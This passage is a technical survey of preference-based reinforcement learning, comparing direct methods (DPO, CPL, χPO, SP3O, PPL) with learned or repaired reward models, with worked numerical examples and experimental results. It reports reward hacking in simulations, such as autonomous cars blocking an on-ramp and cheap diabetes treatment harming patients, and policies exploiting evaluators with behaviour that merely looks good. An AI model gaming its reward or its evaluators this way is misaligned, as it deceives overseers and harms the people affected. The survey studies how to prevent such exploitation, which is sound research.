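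DPO's advantage with plentiful data is less clear than this suggests. At a fixed β, the part of DPO's shortfall that comes from staying close to the reference policy doesn't disappear as comparisons accumulate. Reducing β shrinks this part but increases the other. Nika and colleagues find that the best compromise is a β of about √(d_P/n), which gives DPO a shortfall of about the same size. The two-stage route then needs fewer comparisons whenever the reward has fewer dimensions than the policy. In their analysis, β can even be zero for this route, but with a neural reward model that would remove a common safeguard against overoptimisation.

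Both bounds also include a factor that grows when the comparisons barely vary some feature, so a separate reward model doesn't fix poor coverage. Nika and colleagues note that pessimism can reduce the problem for explicit rewards, but the standard methods they compare don't use it.

The analysis also covers the case where the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the features. If the best linear fit is off by at most ε, the two-stage bound gains a term of 2ε that no amount of data removes. DPO can shrink the corresponding term by lowering β as data accumulate, if its policy class contains the best penalised policy. This result agrees with the top-right case in the table.

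A gap between the two dimensions is especially plausible in control. The Reacher reward needs little more than a distance and a torque penalty, but the policy must convert joint angles and speeds into torques. Nika and colleagues make this general argument when they extend their bounds to Markov decision processes, but they don't prove that simple rewards usually need complicated policies. The extension covers only deterministic transitions and complete trajectories that start from the same state. Its version of DPO fits an occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each state–action pair. CPL and the robot versions of DPO fit action probabilities instead, so the bounds don't apply directly to them.

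Shi and colleagues show that DPO can need more data than learning a reward model, even when the policy and the reward model have the same number of parameters. In their example, a language model writes two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of d features. The best choice of first token also depends on how good the second can be after it, and this future value can depend on all d features, so the policy has a dense target to learn while the reward model has a sparse one. With n preference comparisons, the squared error in predicted reward differences is (k log d)/n for the best sparse reward estimator and d/n for DPO, ignoring constants and smaller terms.

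With d = 1,000, k = 10 and n = 1,000,000 comparisons, these errors are about 0.00007 for the reward estimator and 0.001 for DPO. But this reward estimator directly limits the number of features it uses, which generally makes it hard to compute. The efficient alternative that Shi and colleagues analyse guarantees only √(k log d/n), or about 0.008, which is worse than DPO's error. Their lower bound for DPO also applies only when n is at least on the order of d², which is a million here. The proof therefore doesn't establish an advantage for a reward estimator that is practical to compute. Their experiments are better practical evidence. When they cut the training data from 9,000 comparisons to 1,000, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on two kinds of preference.

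These arguments assume that people judge behavior by its return. If they judge it by regret, as CPL assumes, the reward network learns the optimal advantage. That is the optimal policy's log-probability, rescaled, so the reward network's target is no simpler than the policy's.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

An explicit model doesn't have to start from nothing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from a reward that a person has written and use comparisons to correct it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), adds a neural network g to the original reward:

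repaired reward = hand-written reward + g(s, a, s′).

PBRR starts with g at zero. In each round, it trains a policy on the current reward and runs it alongside a reference policy, which can be mediocre. People compare trajectories from the two policies, and PBRR refits g to all the comparisons so far. Unlike a fixed dataset, this process shows people the exploits the latest policy has found.

The loss for g has three terms. The first is the usual cross-entropy on the comparisons. The second penalises any correction to trajectories that the original reward ranked correctly. The third covers pairs that it ranked wrongly, and penalises corrections to only the preferred trajectory. Suppose the hand-written reward gives 10 to a trajectory that exploits it and 7 to one from the reference policy, and a person prefers the reference. Adding 5 to the reference trajectory or subtracting 5 from the exploit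 would put the reference ahead by 2, so the cross-entropy is the same. The third term, before weighting, is 25 for the addition and 0 for the subtraction. PBRR therefore tends to lower the reward of bad behaviour. Raising the reference's reward would encourage the policy to copy the reference, which happened on the tomato grid when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the second and third terms.

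PBRR was tested on the tomato grid and three larger simulations in which maximising the hand-written reward leads to bad behaviour. A program generated the preferences from the true reward.

| Simulation | Hand-written reward | Behaviour it produced | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average vehicle speed | Autonomous cars block the on-ramp so that highway traffic stays fast | 361 |
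| Pandemic | Health and economic outcomes, without the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Glucose | Mainly the financial cost of treating a patient with type 1 diabetes | Cheap treatment at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |

After two corrections, PBRR had a substantially higher true return than every alternative in the pandemic and glucose simulations and on the tomato grid. In traffic, it matched a reward model learned from scratch. The alternatives also included other ways to correct the hand-written reward and a penalty for leaving the reference policy. With nine runs per method, PBRR was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round in every task except traffic, and no alternative was significantly better once comparisons had begun. It also surpassed the reference policy in all four tasks. These results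 support repairing a reward over learning one from scratch, but the experiments did not test a direct preference method.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained new policies on the repaired rewards. This tests whether a reward works apart from the policy that helped shape it. Ibarz and colleagues did the same with their frozen reward models. The new policies were near-optimal in all three larger simulations when training lasted as long as it had during the repair. With longer training, performance held or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but in glucose monitoring the true return eventually fell as the algorithm kept maximising the repaired reward.

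Repairing the reward therefore doesn't end exploitation. The comparisons had probably corrected only the exploits that a policy could find in the original training time, and policies trained for longer found others. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. Their recommendation implies that the reward's safety depends partly on how much a policy is optimised against it.

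Their theoretical guarantee is consistent with the decline. They prove that once the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free preferences based on regret, comparisons between all trajectories the two policies can produce, and a policy that is optimal for the repaired reward. The guarantee doesn't rule out another policy that scores well under the repaired reward and badly under the true one.

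Reward repair also needs a useful initial reward. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the hand-written reward for the tomato grid with a randomly initialised network, PBRR didn't reach near-optimal performance. They suggest learning a reward from scratch in such cases.

### What the extra model costs

Supporters of direct training mainly reply that each extra component requires computation and tuning and can introduce errors. PBRR trains a policy with PPO in every round. In the traffic task, one round took 100 training iterations, each with a batch of 80,000 steps, even after Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had reduced both settings to save time. PBRR also has to run flawed policies to obtain its comparisons, which is acceptable in a simulator but may be dangerous with a real patient or robot. CPL can train on existing recordings without running a policy.

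Tuning can also depend on information that a real project lacks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the size and training settings of their reward networks using comparisons that included trajectories from a policy trained on the true reward. Nobody would have such a policy outside a simulator. P-IQL's results are also sensitive to tuning.

The second stage can also fail when the reward is right. Shi and colleagues' result for weak policies assumes that reinforcement learning finds the best available policy, but in Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues' sentiment task, DPO beat PPO even though PPO trained on the true reward. In several of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' tasks, small changes in the learned reward also caused large changes in the policy's performance, so methods other than PBRR got worse or oscillated as they received more preferences.

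A team that trains a policy directly on preferences can still use a separate reward model for testing. It could train the policy with CPL, fit a reward model to other comparisons, and use that model only to flag suspicious behaviour. The policy then could not exploit the reward model during training. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward score would bring back some of the risk, because that choice is a weak form of optimisation against the model.

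## What keeps the policy within the range of the data

Many policies fit the same comparisons equally well, including some that mostly take actions nobody compared. Whether direct training avoids overoptimisation therefore depends on what else keeps the policy to behaviour that the comparisons cover. Some researchers change the loss to favour recorded actions, which suits a fixed dataset. Others let the policy move away from the old data and ask people to compare its new behaviour.

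### Down-weighting the rejected clip

Hejna and colleagues add a conservative regulariser to CPL, adapted from the λ in DPPO. It multiplies the score of the rejected clip by a constant λ between 0 and 1, so the loss for one comparison becomes

−log { exp S(σ⁺) / [exp S(σ⁺) + exp λS(σ⁻)] }.

Halving the probabilities of all the compared actions now raises the loss instead of leaving it unchanged, because the fall in the preferred clip's score counts in full and the fall in the rejected clip's score counts only in part.

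In the single-state example, the original policy gives the preferred action a probability of 0.6 and the rejected action 0.2. With λ = 0.5, the rejected action's probability enters the formula as its square root, 0.447. The predicted preference is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.447) = 0.573, and the loss is 0.557. The drifted policy, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, has a predicted preference of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.316) = 0.487 and a loss of 0.720, so the two policies no longer have the same loss.

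| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen | Loss without λ | Loss with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.288 | 0.557 |
| Both compared actions halved | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.288 | 0.720 |
| Unseen action reduced | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.288 | 0.519 |
| Preferred action almost abandoned | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 0.010 | 0.693 |

Proposition 2 in the CPL paper states the tie-breaking property formally. If a policy has the same plain loss on two comparisons, the regularised loss is lower for the comparison whose clips the policy gives a higher probability. In the proof, equal plain losses require the preferred clips' scores to differ by the same amount δ between the two comparisons as the rejected clips' scores. This difference cancels in the plain loss, but δ(1 − λ) remains in the regularised loss. In the example, δ is log 2, or 0.69, and half of it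 remains.

The proposition fixes the policy and varies the comparison, while training does the reverse, but the same algebra applies to both. However, the proposition only ranks candidates that were tied, so the best policy can still give nearly all its probability to unseen actions. A policy that takes the preferred action 1% of the time and the rejected one once in a hundred million gives unseen actions almost 99% of its probability, yet its regularised loss is only 0.010. A sensible policy that gives the preferred, rejected and unseen actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.01 and 0.09 has a higher loss of 0.105. When every label favours the same action, the regularised loss still approaches zero as long as the rejected action becomes rare enough.

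Contradictory labels remove this loophole. If the first action wins three comparisons and loses one, the regularised loss is lowest when the policy takes the two compared actions about 77% and 23% of the time and never takes the unseen one. Without λ, any policy that takes the two compared actions in a 3:1 ratio would minimise the loss.

The regulariser also stops the policy's mean torque from falling without end in the example where a torque of 1 is preferred to a torque of 2. With the regulariser, the loss is lowest at a mean of 1 − λ/(1 − λ), which is 0.89 for λ = 0.1, 0 for λ = 0.5 and −8 for λ = 0.9. A high λ therefore still lets the mean fall far below the torques in the data. On the Drawer Open task, Hejna and colleagues found that CPL generally did well with every λ they tried, but that more tuning of λ would have improved it.

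### Imitation and the reference policy

CPL usually begins with behavioural cloning. In the main experiments, the policy learned to imitate all the clips in the preference data, preferred and rejected, before training on the comparisons. This pretraining helped in some cases and hurt in others. Hejna and colleagues suggest it helps when actions absent from the data are especially harmful. But it only sets the starting point, and nothing in the plain loss pulls the policy back if later updates move it away.

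A variant called CPL (BC) keeps imitating the recorded actions throughout training. It subtracts β times their average log-probability from the loss, which penalises the policy for making any of them rare. Because the recordings include the rejected clips, this term also stops the probability of a rejected action from falling to zero, which λ alone does not do. Hejna and colleagues still chose λ for their main results because it performed best.

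Another variant, CPL (KL), assumes that people judge clips by a regret that already includes a penalty for leaving a reference policy. It replaces each log π(a|s) with log [π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)], where π_ref is trained by behavioural cloning. This makes it a version of DPO for clips with many steps. With few comparisons, it leaves the same ties between policies, so it may not keep the policy close to the reference. With a reference of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the original and drifted policies both have a loss of 0.288, because the two compared actions have the same reference probability, which cancels along with everything else they share. Hejna and colleagues combined this form with λ. At λ = 0.5, the loss becomes 0.386 for the original policy and 0.511 for the drifted one.

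Gong and colleagues use the KL form without λ as the preference part of PRESA. Their safety part may supply some of the missing restraint. It raises the score of each safe clip relative to the average score of the data, and the algorithm treats that average as a constant when computing an update. Each safe clip therefore raises the probability of recorded actions, whatever happens to other clips.

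### Coverage of one policy or of all

λ and imitation are practical devices with little theory behind them. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, look for a direct method with a proof. They ask whether overoptimisation is unavoidable because the comparisons lack information, or whether existing algorithms use the information badly.

They measure how well data from a reference policy cover another policy π by

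C(π) = E[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)]

where E is the average over the actions that π takes. If the two policies are identical, C is 1. A policy that always takes an action that the reference takes half the time has C = 2. If the reference takes that action only once in 200 times, C is 200. A reward learned from the comparisons becomes less reliable as C grows, with an average error of up to the order of √C.

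Some algorithms have a guarantee under single-policy coverage, which means they can match any policy that the data cover well, using a number of comparisons that depends only on that policy's C. Under all-policy coverage, the number depends on the largest C of any policy the algorithm could output, so one badly covered policy can ruin the result even if a good, well-covered policy is available. Huang and colleagues cite earlier results that give both DPO and PPO with a KL penalty only this weaker guarantee.

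The KL divergence is a poor substitute for C because it grows only logarithmically as an action becomes rarer in the data, so the penalty grows far too slowly to match the loss of reliability. For the two policies above, the divergence is log 2 = 0.69 and log 200 = 5.3. Making an action a hundred times rarer multiplies C by 100 but adds only 4.6 to the KL divergence.

### A case in which the KL penalty fails

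Huang and colleagues demonstrate the failure with one decision and four actions. The version below assumes 100 comparisons and a β of 0.1.

| Action | Reference policy | True reward | Mistaken reward | DPO | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 93% |
| Good but rare | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | under 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Bad and rare | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 60% | 3% |
| Useless | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 4% |

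The learner considers only two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the values of the rare actions. There is a 13% chance that neither rare action appears in any comparison. In that case, both reward functions fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one.

DPO then takes the bad action 60% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.20, which is worse than the reference policy's 0.26. The two actions that people did compare also become less likely, as happened in many language-model experiments. The chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues earns 0.47 with the same mistaken reward and β. Always taking the baseline would earn 0.5.

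A larger β doesn't solve DPO's problem, because a penalty strong enough to keep the policy off the bad action also keeps it on the useless one. DPO's best result on this example is about 0.42, at a β of roughly 0.22, while the chi-squared method reaches 0.48 at its best β. As the number of comparisons grows and the rare actions become correspondingly rarer, both methods, each at its best β, approach the baseline's reward, but DPO does so exponentially more slowly.

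Adding an imitation term to DPO doesn't help either. The policies that follow from the two reward functions give the recorded actions exactly the same probabilities, so a term that depends only on those actions has the same value for both policies. CPL's λ would fail for the same reason. This failure depends on an artificial restriction to two reward functions, since a more flexible learner could make both rare actions unlikely. But neural networks also extrapolate to actions they have never seen, and we can't use the comparisons to check the result.

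In this example, no algorithm could have identified the good rare action from the data, but doing worse than the reference policy was avoidable.

### Changing the link function

The chi-squared method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. DPO turns the ratio z = π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) into an implicit reward of β log z. χPO uses

β(z + log z)

and leaves the rest of the loss almost the same. The extra z comes from the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2 and so measures coverage directly. Huang and colleagues would have preferred to use this divergence alone, but its best policy can set a probability to exactly zero, and the implicit reward can then no longer be recovered from the policy. The logarithm keeps every probability positive. Its weight can be as small as one likes without changing the guarantee.

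For common actions, the logarithm dominates when z is small, and the two methods behave alike. They differ when an action becomes much more likely than under the reference policy. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply an action's probability by up to about e¹⁰, or 22,000. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is on the order of 1 + 1/β, or 11. An action that the reference policy takes 1 time in 200 therefore stays fairly rare, even if its reward is greatly overestimated.

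The new link function also gives the two tied policies in the three-action example different losses. With β = 1, the original policy has a loss of 0.116 and the drifted policy 0.184. Before clipping, however, the policy that almost abandons the preferred action has a loss of 0.010, so the loss alone doesn't exclude it. χPO clips the difference between two implicit rewards at twice the range of the true reward, so lowering a rejected action's probability past that point doesn't reduce the loss further. The proof also assumes a limit on the difference between any two actions' implicit rewards, and the policy that almost abandons the preferred action would exceed any reasonable limit.

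Under these conditions, Theorem 3.1 states that χPO falls short of any chosen policy π\* by at most the order of

√(C(π\*) log|Π| / n)

where n is the number of comparisons and |Π| is the number of policies that the network can represent. In the four-action case, matching the rare action (C = 200) takes a hundred times as many comparisons as matching the baseline (C = 2). The hidden factor grows exponentially with the range of the true reward, which comes from the Bradley–Terry formula.

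The theorem also requires that the network can represent the best policy under the mixed penalty. The best β depends on C(π\*), which nobody knows in advance, and Huang and colleagues see no clear way to choose β from data. A default β gives a weaker bound, with C(π\*) outside the square root. They also prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee under single-policy coverage if people's preferences don't follow any reward.

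They also prove a similar guarantee for the two-stage pipeline when it uses a chi-squared penalty in place of the KL penalty, and this bound doesn't need the limit on implicit rewards. DPO overoptimises in the four-action example without a separate reward model, and the chi-squared penalty works with or without one, so the type of penalty prevents overoptimisation here, rather than the removal of the reward model.

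Later theoretical results narrow the case against KL. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* also finds that chi-squared regularisation is strictly better in the worst case, but that the difference is limited when the policies stay near the reference. With two actions, raising one action's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a divergence of 0.020 by either measure. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.6 gives 17.6 by chi-squared and 2.1 by KL. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports that single-policy coverage is necessary and sufficient for one-step problems whose objective includes a KL penalty. This result describes what some algorithm can achieve, but doesn't show that DPO achieves it.

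In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), KL is well suited to fine-tuning that starts from a good imitation policy and makes small corrections.

### From one decision to many

The proof for χPO covers one-step problems, in which a person compares two complete responses to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues tested the method on text summaries. Pairs of robot clips rarely meet the conditions under which DPO's constant cancels, so a version of CPL that uses χPO's link function would need its own proof.

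Coverage is also harder to achieve over many steps, because the ratios multiply. If C is 1.1 in every state, the policy differs only slightly at each step from the one that produced the data, but C for a whole 64-step clip is 1.1⁶⁴, or about 446.

*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives guarantees for tasks with many steps that depend on how well the data cover the optimal policy. But its analysis relies on a class of reward functions, so it doesn't show that a direct method can achieve them. For a simple version of the algorithm, the required sample size includes a term that grows with the square of the coverage coefficient for whole trajectories. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) handles uncertain transitions and a KL penalty, but it learns from rewards, not comparisons. None of these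 results applies to CPL on pairs of robot clips.

### Comparing new behaviour every round

The other remedy is to collect new comparisons throughout training. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) presents a direct method that does this, called Segment Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization. It has no reward model or value network, and it allows uncertain transitions and clips that start in different states.

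Each round begins by freezing a copy of the current policy as the reference. The reference acts in the environment, and the algorithm cuts its trajectories into clips of L steps and pairs them at random. Several evaluators vote on each pair. The algorithm converts the share of votes p for the first clip into an estimated difference in return,

D = log [p/(1 − p)].

If 40 of 50 evaluators choose the first clip, D is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Estimating D requires repeated votes because one vote shows only which clip won. Even with 50 votes, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.35.

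D includes more than the rewards within the clips. Assmus and colleagues assume that evaluators also judge, with a bounded error ν, how well the reference policy would do after each clip ends.

The algorithm then updates the policy several times using the same votes. For each action in the first clip, it divides the new policy's probability of that action by the reference policy's. It does the same for the second clip, but with the previous version of the policy in place of the new one. It then multiplies D by all these ratios. Raising this product makes the actions in better clips more likely. Suppose D is 1.39, the first clip has five actions, and the second clip's ratios are all 1. If the new policy makes each action in the first clip 10% more likely than the reference does, the product rises from 1.39 to 1.39 × 1.1⁵ ≈ 2.24.

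Clipping limits how far training pushes the policy from the reference. It applies to the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference. With the setting that Assmus and colleagues used for robots, a ratio above 1.2 counts as 1.2 in the better clip, and a ratio below 0.8 counts as 0.8 in the worse one. Once every action in the better clip is 20% more likely, the policy gains nothing from raising those probabilities further. The CPL and DPO losses keep falling as the gap between the two clips widens. After a few updates, the clipped algorithm discards the votes, freezes the new policy as the reference and starts again.

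Theorem 1 shows that if the policy equals the reference and evaluators judge the future correctly, the gradient this procedure computes from clips is the gradient of the full task's return, up to a positive constant factor. The result is exact only at the start of a round, before the policy moves away from the reference.

The choice of L involves a compromise. For N time steps shown to evaluators, the error in an estimated return is at most

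[1/(1 − γ)] √(L log(2/δ)/N) + γᴸ⁻¹ν

with probability 1 − δ. Short clips provide more comparisons for the same viewing time, but they depend more on the evaluator's guess about the future. With γ = 0.99, going from 5 to 50 steps reduces the weight on that guess from 0.96 to 0.61 and makes the first term about three times larger.

### The robot-control tests

Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other methods that use no reward model. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to new pairs of trajectories from the current policy. P3O, which SP3O generalises, applies probability ratios and clipping to whole trajectories. ZPG, a zeroth-order method, perturbs the policy's parameters, compares the behaviour before and after, and uses the result to choose an update without computing a gradient.

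The tests used three simulated bodies: a four-legged ant, a running "half-cheetah" and a swimmer. Every policy started from random parameters and received 100 updates, each using 10 new trajectories. This gave 45 pairs per update for Online DPO and P3O and 25 for ZPG. SP3O used clips of 5, 20 or 50 steps, with as many pairs as would fit within the total time steps of the 45 trajectory pairs. A program cast 50 votes on each pair according to the true reward. The table shows how average reward per step changed as the task became longer, over 100 runs per setting.

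| Task | SP3O | Online DPO | P3O | ZPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Improved | Improved | Flat | Declined |
| Half-cheetah | Flat | Declined | Flat | Declined |
| Swimmer | Improved | Declined | Declined | Declined |

At the longest horizon, SP3O beat the other methods on all three tasks with at least one of its three clip lengths, though choosing the best of three gives it some advantage. It also received many more votes, since evaluators can judge more short clips than long trajectories in the same number of time steps. This is a benefit of clips if viewing time is the main limit on collecting votes, but less so if the number of votes is also limited.

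In a further test on the half-cheetah, Assmus and colleagues varied the viewing budget from a sixteenth to twice the original, with 4,000 runs. The best clip length rose with the budget, as the error bound predicts. They also compared clipping with a KL penalty and with no restraint. Clipping did best on the ant and the half-cheetah, and all three performed comparably on the swimmer.

These experiments support comparing clips over comparing whole trajectories. They can't show that direct training resists exploitation better than the two-stage pipeline, because no baseline had a reward model. The votes also came from the true reward, and for SP3O the program took each clip's future from what actually happened later in the same trajectory, so bad behaviour could not look good to the evaluator.

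### What a policy could still exploit

Collecting new votes each round largely solves the problem of a policy reaching inputs where a learned score is wrong. SP3O scores only clips that the reference policy has just produced, and it carries no scores over to the next round. If an update accidentally makes an unjudged action more likely, that action soon appears in new clips, and evaluators can vote against it. The error can last for a round, but no stored score reinforces it after that. This correction works only if the action appears in the sampled clips, so a rare and dangerous action may go unnoticed for some time.

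A policy trained on human preferences can still exploit the evaluators, because training favours whatever wins their votes, including behaviour that merely looks good on video. Evaluators can easily misjudge what would happen after a clip ends. A robot arm that repeatedly reaches towards a handle may look promising in every clip and never open the drawer, much like the Atari agents of Ibarz and colleagues that got stuck in "reward pits". Collecting more votes reduces random error but doesn't correct a mistake that most evaluators share.

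New comparisons also don't make a limited policy network more capable, as the results of Shi and colleagues on online DPO show.

### Lost improvement or more labels

Keeping a policy near the data limits improvement when the best behaviour is outside them. In the four-action case, the chi-squared method gets only the baseline's reward of 0.5, although another action has a reward of 1. Similarly, if the unseen action in the three-action example were the best one, the drifted policy would be an improvement, but the λ regulariser would penalise it. However, a policy can stay near the data without merely copying them. In the MetaWorld tests of Hejna and colleagues, CPL with λ consistently beat imitation of the best recorded episodes.

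An online method could find the better action, but it would need a lot of data. The reference policy takes that action once in 200 attempts, so evaluators would rarely see it. Even when they did, a reward of 1 beats a reward of 0.5 in only 62% of votes under the Bradley–Terry formula, so the algorithm would need many votes to distinguish the improvement from chance.

Control requires much more labelling. With 45 pairs per update and 50 votes per pair, Online DPO and P3O need 225,000 votes for a training run of 100 updates. With trajectories of 1,000 steps and clips of 50, SP3O would use 900 pairs per update, or 4.5 million votes per run. Those votes would take 5,000 hours at four seconds each, which is about the pace of the contractors in Christiano and colleagues' study. That study used 700 human comparisons per task, because its reward model reused what it had learned from each one. Online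 training also requires running a half-trained policy on the robot to produce the clips.

Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain. They suggest replacing some of the votes with a rule-based program, an AI evaluator or a learned preference model, but warn that a preference model may bring back problems like those of a reward model, since the policy would again train against an estimate of what people want.

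## What happens when preferences are misread or mistaken

Keeping a policy near the data helps only if the comparisons reliably indicate the intended behaviour. Errors can arise before training starts, either because the learning method assumes the wrong preference model and misinterprets a sound judgement, or because the judgement itself is wrong. Most experiments on these errors used explicit reward models, so applying their results to direct methods is partly inference.

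### Two ways to read the same choice

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Two clips each show it taking 2 steps from a point 5 steps away. It ends 3 steps from the goal in the first clip and 7 steps away in the second. It doesn't reach the goal in either, so both clips have a partial return of −2. The partial-return model therefore gives them equal chances of being preferred, as in the drawer example.

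With deterministic transitions and no discounting, a clip's regret is

V\*(first state) − [G(σ) + V\*(last state)].

Here V\* is minus the number of steps left. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

The two models can also favour opposite clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox et al.) compares a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, which ends before the crash, with a clip of a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the second clip's return and the crash happens after the first clip ends. The second clip has the lower regret, and most people would probably choose it.

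When transitions are random, regret depends on the decision, while partial return depends on the outcome. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives either +11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average, but if the +11 becomes +9, the safe action is better. In both cases, someone who always picks the clip with the higher partial return ranks the risky action's good outcome above the safe action and its bad outcome below. Even unlimited comparisons of this kind would not reveal which action is better. Someone who judges by regret prefers clips of the better action regardless of the outcome. Inconsistent choices partly fix the problem with partial return, because how often someone prefers one clip to another then reflects how much their partial returns differ.

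### A test with human choices

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They first learned to drive a delivery van around small grid maps, with rewards described as dollars. On the 10 × 10 test map, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each step cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, coins added $1, and roadblocks subtracted $1.

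Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Knox and colleagues removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects. On held-out choices, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the actual choice. Regret was the better predictor, but neither model predicted individual choices with much confidence, partly because subjects could answer "same", and no model can achieve a loss below 0.69 on that answer.

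Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more from start to end, so partial return does not fully account for their preferences.

Knox and colleagues next used each model to learn a reward from the human choices and computed the best policy for that reward. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies. With 18 to 91 preferences, the regret model did so more often than the partial return model. Enough data therefore made up for partial return's lower accuracy in this task, but the data included a second batch of clips chosen to help partial return. Without that batch, the policies learned under partial return did worse than random driving.

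### Why the choice matters more for direct training

These tests fitted a reward and then planned with it. CPL instead substitutes the policy for the optimal advantage, which is valid only if people judge by regret. A wrong assumption about how people choose therefore directly affects the policy.

Suppose a robot can press a button for a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or walk to a shelf for a reward of 0 now and 10 later. People see clips of a single step and judge them by partial return, so they choose the button 73% of the time. With α = 1, CPL trains the policy to press the button 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to the same choices correctly assigns the button 1 more reward at that step. If other comparisons reveal the reward at the shelf, reinforcement learning can find that walking there is better. Longer clips would reduce CPL's problem because they would include more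 of the consequences.

Assuming partial return when people judge by regret does less harm, since the two-stage pipeline can in theory still reach the best policy.

CPL can also make good actions less likely when clips start in different states. In one clip, a robot might earn 5 in an easy state, while in another it takes the best available action in a hard state and earns 0. A person who judges by partial return will almost always choose the first clip. CPL can fit that choice by lowering the probability of the action in the hard state, and the lost probability may go to actions that nobody recorded. A misread preference can thus cause the drift outside the data that λ and similar regularisers are meant to prevent. Both examples are inferences from the form of CPL's loss, since Knox and colleagues compared the two preference models only with explicit rewards.

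### Poor behaviour that looks like bad luck

Even if people do judge by regret, CPL miscalculates it for weak policies, according to Cho and colleagues, because it assumes that optimal behaviour follows every action. Suppose an expert policy earns 20 by reaching into a narrow shelf and 10 by reaching into an open bin, while a clumsy policy earns 0 at the shelf and 10 at the bin. People prefer the shelf in the expert's clips and the bin in the clumsy policy's clips. A learner that doesn't know which policy produced each clip may conclude that reaching into the shelf sometimes fails by chance.

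Their method, Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL), corrects the score with the policy p that produced the clip. It splits the regret of an action into two parts:

V\*(s) − Qᵖ(s, a) = [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)] + [Q\*(s, a) − Qᵖ(s, a)].

The first part is the cost of the action itself, which equals −α log π\*(a|s) by the identity behind CPL. The second is the cost of what p does afterwards. Cho and colleagues prove that it equals αD(s, a), where D is the expected discounted sum of the KL divergences of p from the optimal policy in the states that p visits after the action. PPL puts the trained policy π in place of π\*, both in the first part and inside D, and gives a clip the score

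S(σ) = Σ α [log π(aₜ|sₜ) − D(sₜ, aₜ)].

PPL uses the same cross-entropy loss as CPL. For example, with α = 1, suppose the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.6 in each of two one-step clips. One clip comes from an expert (D = 0) and the other from a weak policy (D = 2). CPL gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, while PPL gives the expert's clip an 88% chance.

Calculating D exactly would require many runs of each policy p. PPL instead averages log [p(a|s)/π(a|s)] over the next L recorded actions. With L = 0, the correction disappears and PPL becomes CPL.

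Cho and colleagues tested PPL on six MetaWorld tasks. One set of clips came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and a mixed set added clips from policies that succeeded 20% of the time. Each set had a dense version (all pairs) and a sparse version (one pair per clip). The table gives success rates in percent, averaged here over the six tasks.

| Data | Imitation of preferred clips | CPL | P-IQL | PPL |
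|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single source, dense | 58.4 | 50.9 | 62.7 | 68.2 |
| Single source, sparse | 55.4 | 51.1 | 68.7 | 71.7 |
| Mixed sources, dense | 42.7 | 34.1 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| Mixed sources, sparse | 44.0 | 40.4 | 57.8 | 66.2 |

PPL beat CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, and it beat P-IQL in 14. P-IQL did better than PPL on Door Open with every dataset, although P-IQL had a reward model and no policy labels.

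The results only partly support the explanation based on misread regret. Mixing in weaker clips lowered CPL's average by 17 points on dense data and 11 on sparse data. But imitation, which doesn't use a preference formula, fell by 16 and 11 points, so much of CPL's decline may reflect worse data.

A further test replaced the true policy labels with the assumption that each clip came from a policy certain to take the recorded actions. This sets p to 1 throughout, so the correction only gives later actions in a clip more weight and contains no information about which policy acted. Performance on single-source data dropped only slightly, which suggests that much of PPL's advantage there does not come from knowing which policy acted. The drop on mixed data was substantial, which is better evidence that knowing the source matters.

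A program generated the preferences by estimating regret with an expert policy's value function, so the experiment is not evidence that people judge by regret. Cho and colleagues note that their labels may be noisier than those in the original CPL experiments, which could account for some of CPL's low scores.

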